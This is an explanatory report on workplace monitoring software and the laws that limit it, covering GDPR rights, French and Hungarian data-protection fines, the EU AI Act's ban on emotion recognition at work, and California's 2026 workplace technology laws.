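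Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas used their employer's data as evidence of contract violations. Their 2018 contracts let the union bargain over new technology, and one employer introduced an app that told housekeepers what order to clean rooms in. The union asked for the app's data. A member's son wrote a program to search it for days when someone had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed, and within a couple of months they had found hundreds of violations, with dates. Housekeepers also kept paper notes of where the app sent them and drew maps of its zigzag routes, which they showed to the developers during bargaining. The union won back the housekeepers' control over the order of their work, and new provisions made excessive workloads easier to detect.

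A call centre's logs could serve the same purpose. They record to the second when a call runs into an agent's break, and whether she got the lost minutes back. A union with access to the logs could add up the break time that all the agents lost over a year and claim it back as time or pay.

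## Data-protection enforcement and new monitoring laws

In the European Union, a call-centre agent can get the logs used to calculate her score without a union's help. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. An employer has to answer within a month, or three if the request is complex, and normally can't charge. Activity scores, screenshots, call recordings and a supervisor's notes about her are all personal data, though the employer may remove details about customers and colleagues.

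The contracts officer from the earlier example could use a minute-by-minute log to show that she was reading during her idle stretches. She couldn't get her colleagues' figures, which she would need to show that her manager had singled her out. But if 20 agents each asked for their own data, they could pool the results.

A worker who thinks the tracking is unlawful can also complain to her national data protection authority, for free and without a lawyer. If the authority tells her nothing for three months, she can take the authority to court. The authority can inspect the employer, order it to stop the tracking, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

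### Why a signed consent form is weak

Employers often ask staff to sign a form agreeing to be tracked. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if a person gives it freely and can withdraw it without suffering for it. European regulators doubt that most employees can freely refuse their employer. The Colombian agent, for example, agreed in writing to a camera in her bedroom because she feared losing her job.

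Consent would also be awkward for the employer, who would have to switch off the tracker for any worker who changed their mind. Consent can work where workers can refuse without consequences, for instance if a company asks for volunteers to have their mouse movements recorded and managers never learn who declined.

Without consent, the employer needs another legal basis for tracking, usually a "legitimate interest". The employer must have a lawful aim and need the tracking to achieve it, and the worker's interests must not outweigh the employer's. The contracts officer's employer has a lawful aim, since it is entitled to know whether she works her paid hours. It would have more trouble showing that it needs a screenshot every few minutes when it could read the contracts she finishes. It must also collect no more data than the aim requires, tell her clearly what it collects, and assess the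 risks in writing before starting any high-risk monitoring.

If an employer justifies tracking as a legitimate interest, a worker can object for reasons specific to her situation. The employer must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. This is the nearest thing to a general opt-out in European law, but it is weak because the worker has to explain her reasons to her employer, who makes the first decision.

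The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as dismissals. An employer can avoid this restriction by having a manager make the decision, provided the manager does more than approve the software's recommendation.

### A French fine for counting idle minutes

On 19 December 2024 France's data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a small property company €40,000 for monitoring its staff excessively. After complaints, the CNIL had inspected the company and found software that detected inactivity from mouse movement (PILA, *French supervisory body fines real estate company for excessive employee monitoring*, 2025).

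The program took regular screenshots and counted an employee as idle if she didn't type or move the mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes. The company could deduct idle time from her pay if she didn't justify it or make it up. Under the three-minute setting, the contracts officer's 20 minutes of reading would have counted as idle, and she could have lost 20 minutes' pay for time she had worked.

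The CNIL's reasoning would apply to most activity scores. It found that the program didn't measure working time reliably, because someone away from the keyboard may be in a meeting or on the phone. Its screenshots could also capture private messages and passwords. Botchorichvili's *France* concludes more generally that remote working can't justify permanent surveillance.

According to HR Policy Global's *GDPR*, the company said it had used the measures for only 11 weeks and had told employees about the software orally. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the CNIL's finding, reported in law firm Arthur Cox's briefing *Employee monitoring at work* (2025), that the company used the software from September 2021 to October 2022. The CNIL also rejected the oral explanation as inadequate notice. Better notice alone wouldn't have made the monitoring lawful, because the tracking itself was excessive.

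The €40,000 fine covered both the tracker and the company's continuous filming of staff, with sound, to prevent theft. According to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025), the CNIL took the company's small size and turnover into account, so a larger employer could expect a larger fine for using the same software.

### A Hungarian bank that analysed anger

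The Hungarian authority's best-known decision on call analysis arose from another procedure rather than an agent's complaint. *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a summary that the authority wrote and the European Data Protection Board republished, says the authority learned about Budapest Bank's software during that procedure. The authority opened an investigation in 2021.

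The bank recorded every customer service call. Each night, AI software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed the customer's emotional state. It then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees chose whom to call back. The system kept the results with the recording for 45 days.

The bank told customers nothing about the analysis and gave them no way to object, although calling back angry customers was a reasonable aim. It had rated the processing as high-risk in its own impact assessment, but the assessment contained no measures that reduced the risk. In February 2022 the authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, and ordered it to stop analysing customers' emotions. The bank could continue the rest of the processing only if it complied with the GDPR.

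The summary hardly mentions the bank's agents, but the analysis affected them too. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine* reports that the bank also used the results to rate the quality of the agents' work and make them more efficient. The agents benefited from a case that was mainly about customers' rights. Customers are on every recording, and they can complain more safely than agents because they don't depend on the employer for their wages. A union fighting automated call scoring might therefore benefit from looking for customers willing to complain.

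### The EU ban on reading workers' emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. For a large company, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban does not let employers argue that their needs outweigh workers' privacy, as the GDPR's legitimate-interest test does.

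The EU ban on emotion recognition at work covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, software that judges emotion from written text alone falls outside the ban. Software that analyses an agent's voice and prompts her to sound more energetic may therefore be illegal, while software that analyses a transcript and deducts points for the word "ridiculous" may not be.

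The guidelines also allow a call centre to track its customers' emotions. This leaves a fairly large gap, since an employer could rank agents by how angry their customers sound without inferring anything about the agents' own feelings. The GDPR would still apply, and ignoring it can be expensive, as Budapest Bank's fine shows.

The guidelines interpret the exceptions strictly. For example, an employer can't use the safety exception to monitor stress levels across the office. But the guidelines allow emotion recognition for an agent's personal training, as long as the results don't reach human resources or affect her assessment or promotion. Call centres that use one score for both coaching and evaluation would have to separate the two.

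The Act also classes AI that monitors or evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Employers will have to arrange human oversight of it and tell workers and their representatives before using it. These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so guides that give only the 2026 date may be out of date. The proposal didn't postpone the ban on emotion recognition.

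### No general opt-out in the United States

American workers have no general federal right to refuse tracking. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages, with exceptions for consent and some business uses. An employer can usually get this consent by putting a monitoring policy in the staff handbook. *Evaluating trends and challenges in state regulation of workplace technologies*, written for Tech Policy Press by UC Berkeley Labor Center staff, describes how unions have taken their proposals to state legislatures while there is no federal legislation.

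In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the US National Labor Relations Board, proposed in a memo that the board presume an employer's monitoring unlawful if, taken as a whole, it would discourage a reasonable employee from organising. The employer could defend itself by showing a narrow business need, but it would still normally have to tell workers which tools it used, why and how. The acting general counsel, William Cowen, withdrew the memo in February 2025.

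Withdrawing the memo didn't change the law, because the memo had only set out what the general counsel would ask the board to decide. Employers still can't legally spy on union organising, and Meta's petitioners could still cite the National Labor Relations Act in 2026. But the general counsel chooses which cases to bring before the board, so workers lost their best chance of getting a national rule against intrusive tracking without new legislation.

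Since January 2023, California's privacy law has let employees of the larger businesses it covers ask for their data, correct it and, with many exceptions, have it deleted. The employer has 45 days to respond and can take another 45. Employees can also stop a business from selling their data, but not from collecting it.

A California Senate analysis notes that the same law calls for regulations on access to automated decision-making and the right to opt out of it. From 1 January 2027, covered employers that use software to replace human judgment in significant decisions, including dismissals, must give workers notice and access. They must also offer an opt-out, unless they let the worker appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Many employers will probably offer the appeal, which lets them keep using the software for everyone, and neither option stops the tracking that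 supplies its data.

### What California enacted in 2026

On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed four bills on technology at work, three of which limit how employers use it. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), *AB 1883* (2026) and *AB 1331* (2026) reproduce the enacted texts.

| Law | Main rule | Start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 947 | Employers can't discipline or dismiss anyone on the basis of an automated system alone | 1 July 2027 |
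| AB 1883 | Employers can't use AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems | 1 January 2027 |
| AB 1331 | Employers can't monitor workers in workplace bathrooms | 1 January 2027 |

Neither of those laws sets its own effective date, so the January dates come from the state's usual rule. The fourth law, SB 951, concerns layoffs and doesn't limit tracking. When AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses, employers must add information about it to the advance notices that state law already requires for large layoffs, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

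SB 947 is the most important of these for workers whose activity is scored. If an employer relies primarily on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can look at the employee's work, personnel file or evaluations, among other things. If the reviewer finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it.

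However, the reviewer may also corroborate the decision with the same data that produced the score. Suppose the contracts officer works in California and her employer wants to fire her for scoring 67%. A reviewer could open the log, see 20 minutes without input in the hour and confirm the score without learning that she was reading. If he looked at her marked-up contracts instead, he might well find the score misleading, and the employer would have to drop it.

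It's also unclear whether the law covers a simple activity score. Its definition includes data analytics that produce a score but excludes a "calculator", and an employer could argue that software that divides active seconds by 600 is just a calculator. Automated call scoring fits the definition much better.

When the employer tells the employee its decision, it must also give her a written notice stating that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a person corroborated the result, and whom she can contact. She can then ask for a description of her own data. She may already have lost her job by then, so the notice is more useful for challenging a dismissal than for preventing one. If the case goes to a hearing and she can show that the employer used such a system, she doesn't need to see how the software works, because the employer must prove either that it didn't rely primarily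 on the system or that it followed the rules.

AB 1883's ban on emotion recognition is wider than the EU's in one respect. It isn't limited to biometric data, so it could cover software that infers an agent's mood from a transcript. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, said that software designed to score her empathy gave her trouble because she has a hoarse voice, and she called the new laws "a big win for us" (Johnson, 2026, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*). Whether AB 1883 will stop that scoring probably depends on whether empathy counts as an emotional state. A vendor could argue that its software measures how she talks to patients, not what she feels.

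The law still allows employers to track workers in other ways, such as logging keystrokes, taking screenshots and timing calls, as long as the tool doesn't use AI for either of the two banned purposes.

AB 1331 will change even less for tracked office and phone workers. An employer may still check when someone enters and leaves the bathroom, so it could keep counting the minutes an agent is away. An earlier version also covered other areas reserved for employees, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. People who work from home will presumably gain nothing unless a court decides that a home bathroom is "located in the workplace".

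### Who can enforce the new laws

California's Labor Commissioner enforces all three laws, and public prosecutors can bring cases too. The penalty is $500 per violation under SB 947 and up to $500 under the others. SB 947 also bars employers from retaliating against an employee who complains.

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill let workers sue for damages if their employer broke the rules, but later amendments removed this right. Workers would also have been able to get a copy of the last 12 months of data behind a decision, whereas the final law gives them only a description. The amendments also changed "worker" to "employee" and removed most references to "deactivation", the term platforms use for closing someone's account. Freelancers on sites such as Upwork therefore seem to have lost protection that the earlier drafts might have given them.

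Legislators also removed the right to sue from AB 1883, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The final text still allows an employee to recover a penalty but gives no procedure for claiming it. Another state law, the Private Attorneys General Act, lets employees sue on the state's behalf over some breaches of the Labor Code, and the courts may have to decide whether they can use it here.

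SB 947 doesn't apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides its own protection from algorithmic management. A strong union could use this exemption to negotiate better protection, but a weak one might come under pressure to accept vague wording in return for a raise.

### What workers' groups wanted and what employers feared

Two weeks after Newsom signed the bills, the Berkeley Labor Center and a coalition of research and labour groups published *Bossware Comes to California*. "Bossware" is a common name for software that monitors or manages workers. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, writes that the publication draws on the experience of 25 workers in industries including healthcare, warehousing and software engineering, and names dozens of platforms. Lansing concludes that bossware is widespread. The number of platforms is some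 evidence of that, but the experiences of 25 workers can show only what happens to people in those industries, not how often it happens.

Víctor Sánchez, whose organisation belongs to the coalition, told Lansing that some of the workers had been dismissed and couldn't find out whom to speak to. SB 947 deals with this directly by requiring a named contact. The coalition's other demands go further than the new laws:

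| What the coalition wants | What California workers have so far |
| --- | --- |
| Employers, not algorithms, decide, and workers can appeal | A human check on discipline and dismissal, but no general right of appeal |
| Workers know about bossware and can see and correct their data | Notice after a decision under SB 947, and wider rights at businesses the privacy law covers |
| No intrusive or harmful uses | Bans on inferring emotions, collecting neural data and monitoring bathrooms |
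| All workers have protection and can enforce their rights | Enforcement mainly by public officials, with freelancers apparently outside SB 947 |

Employers thought the bills already went too far. Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills*, the California Farm Bureau (2026) complained that SB 947 regulated "low-risk applications" and that AB 1883 severely restricted productivity monitoring.

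The complaint about AB 1883 is hard to defend, since the enacted law expressly permits tools that don't infer emotions or collect neural data. The concern about SB 947's penalties is stronger. A call centre that disciplined 200 agents based on unchecked scores would face $100,000 in penalties if each case counted as one violation, but it could avoid them by having someone review each case.

Newsom had accepted a similar objection a year earlier, in 2025, when he vetoed SB 7, a broader version that would have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used automated decision systems. *California Passes a Bunch of New Employment Laws* (Cardman, 2025) reports that he vetoed it because it would have imposed "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He had a point about innocuous tools, but the legislature could have met it by requiring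 advance notice only of systems that affect discipline or pay. As it is, California employees who are dismissed get notice of the system only when they are dismissed.

The unions didn't get every bill they wanted in 2026 either. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) reports that Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that would affect their members. AB 1221, a bill on workplace surveillance tools, failed in February. Another, SB 238, stalled after its author cancelled a hearing in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB238*.

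### Telling workers and limiting the employer

New York's notice requirement demands little of employers. Since May 2022, private employers that monitor phone calls, email or internet use have had to tell new staff in writing, get their acknowledgement and post a notice, but they can then carry on monitoring. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500 for a first offence, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one.

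Notice still has some value, because many workers don't know whether their employer tracks them. Those who find out can keep private messages off the computer, compare notes or start a petition. But a notice rarely includes the score that will get them fired. It can also help the employer, who can later say that the worker knew about the monitoring and stayed.

Under the British data protection regulator's guidance, monitoring must be necessary, proportionate and transparent, Lewis Silkin notes. In February 2024 the regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on decisions made by software alone, though people can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. The government has also consulted on workplace monitoring technologies.

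Australia has no single national law on workplace tracking. Since 2005, New South Wales has required employers to give staff 14 days' written notice before monitoring their computers, unless staff agree to a shorter period. In November 2025 the state government introduced a bill that would also treat excessive monitoring and unreasonable performance targets as risks to health and safety. Employers would then have to consider whether a target was harmful, even if staff knew about it.

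| Measure | Does the employer have to tell workers? | Does it limit the tracking or its use? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | Yes | Yes, the employer needs a legal basis and can't collect more than necessary |
| EU ban on emotion recognition | Not applicable | Yes, with medical and safety exceptions |
| New York's notice law | Yes, on hiring | No |
| California's privacy law | Yes | Somewhat, mainly for automated decisions |
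| SB 947 | Only after a decision | Yes, for discipline and dismissal |
| AB 1883 | No | Yes, for emotions and neural data |
| New South Wales law of 2005 | Yes, usually 14 days ahead | Only in part |

The limits in this table depend more on enforcement than the notice requirements do. A worker knows whether she received a notice, but she usually can't tell whether software has inferred her mood from a recording.

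### Whether the fines are large enough

The condition under which evasion is worthwhile, g > p × L, can also apply to an employer who breaks the law. Suppose an unlawful tracker saves a company €30,000 a year, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone complains and the regulator fines the company €40,000. The expected fine is €2,000 a year, so the company keeps the tracker. With the same 5% chance, the fine would have to exceed €600,000 to deter the company, which is close to what Budapest Bank paid.

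Those savings and odds are invented, and most employers don't calculate this way. A company also has to pay lawyers and may have to remove the system. The threat of bad publicity is limited, since the CNIL made public only 12 of the 87 sanctions it imposed in 2024, according to its *Sanctions and corrective measures*.

Fines for monitoring workers vary widely. The CNIL fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million, about 3% of its 2021 turnover, partly for a system that timed workers' inactivity through their scanners. The decision, announced in January 2024, ended four years of proceedings that began with workers' complaints and the first inspections, according to Vie publique's *Surveillance des salariés* (2024). IAPP's *CNIL issues 10 consolidated penalties to public, private entities* describes ten much smaller sanctions, which totalled €97,000, an average of €9,700 each. Some of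 these were for filming employees at their workstations or tracking drivers during breaks.

If a call centre lost 8% of its staff each month, as the Irish sales centre did, only about 2% of those present when a colleague complained would still be there for a decision four years later. The French property company's case was quicker, but the CNIL fined the company 26 months after it had stopped using the software. Employees who had left by then got no relief from the tracking, though the decision may have protected people at other companies whose managers read about it.

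Orders can help workers more than fines because they can stop the tracking. The CNIL issued 180 compliance orders in 2024, about twice its number of sanctions, though these covered every kind of data protection problem. Under the new laws, California's Labor Commissioner will be able to order temporary relief during an investigation. If the commissioner uses that power quickly, an agent might keep her job while officials check how her employer used her score.

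Without such an order, SB 947's penalty looks small compared with the harm. An agent on $20 an hour who spends two months out of work after an unlawful dismissal loses about $6,900, while her employer's civil penalty is $500, about 7% of that. The commissioner or a prosecutor can ask a court for more, including punitive damages, but must first decide that her case is worth bringing. The French fine also went to the state, so an employee whose pay the company had docked for reading or talking on the phone would have had to claim the money back separately.
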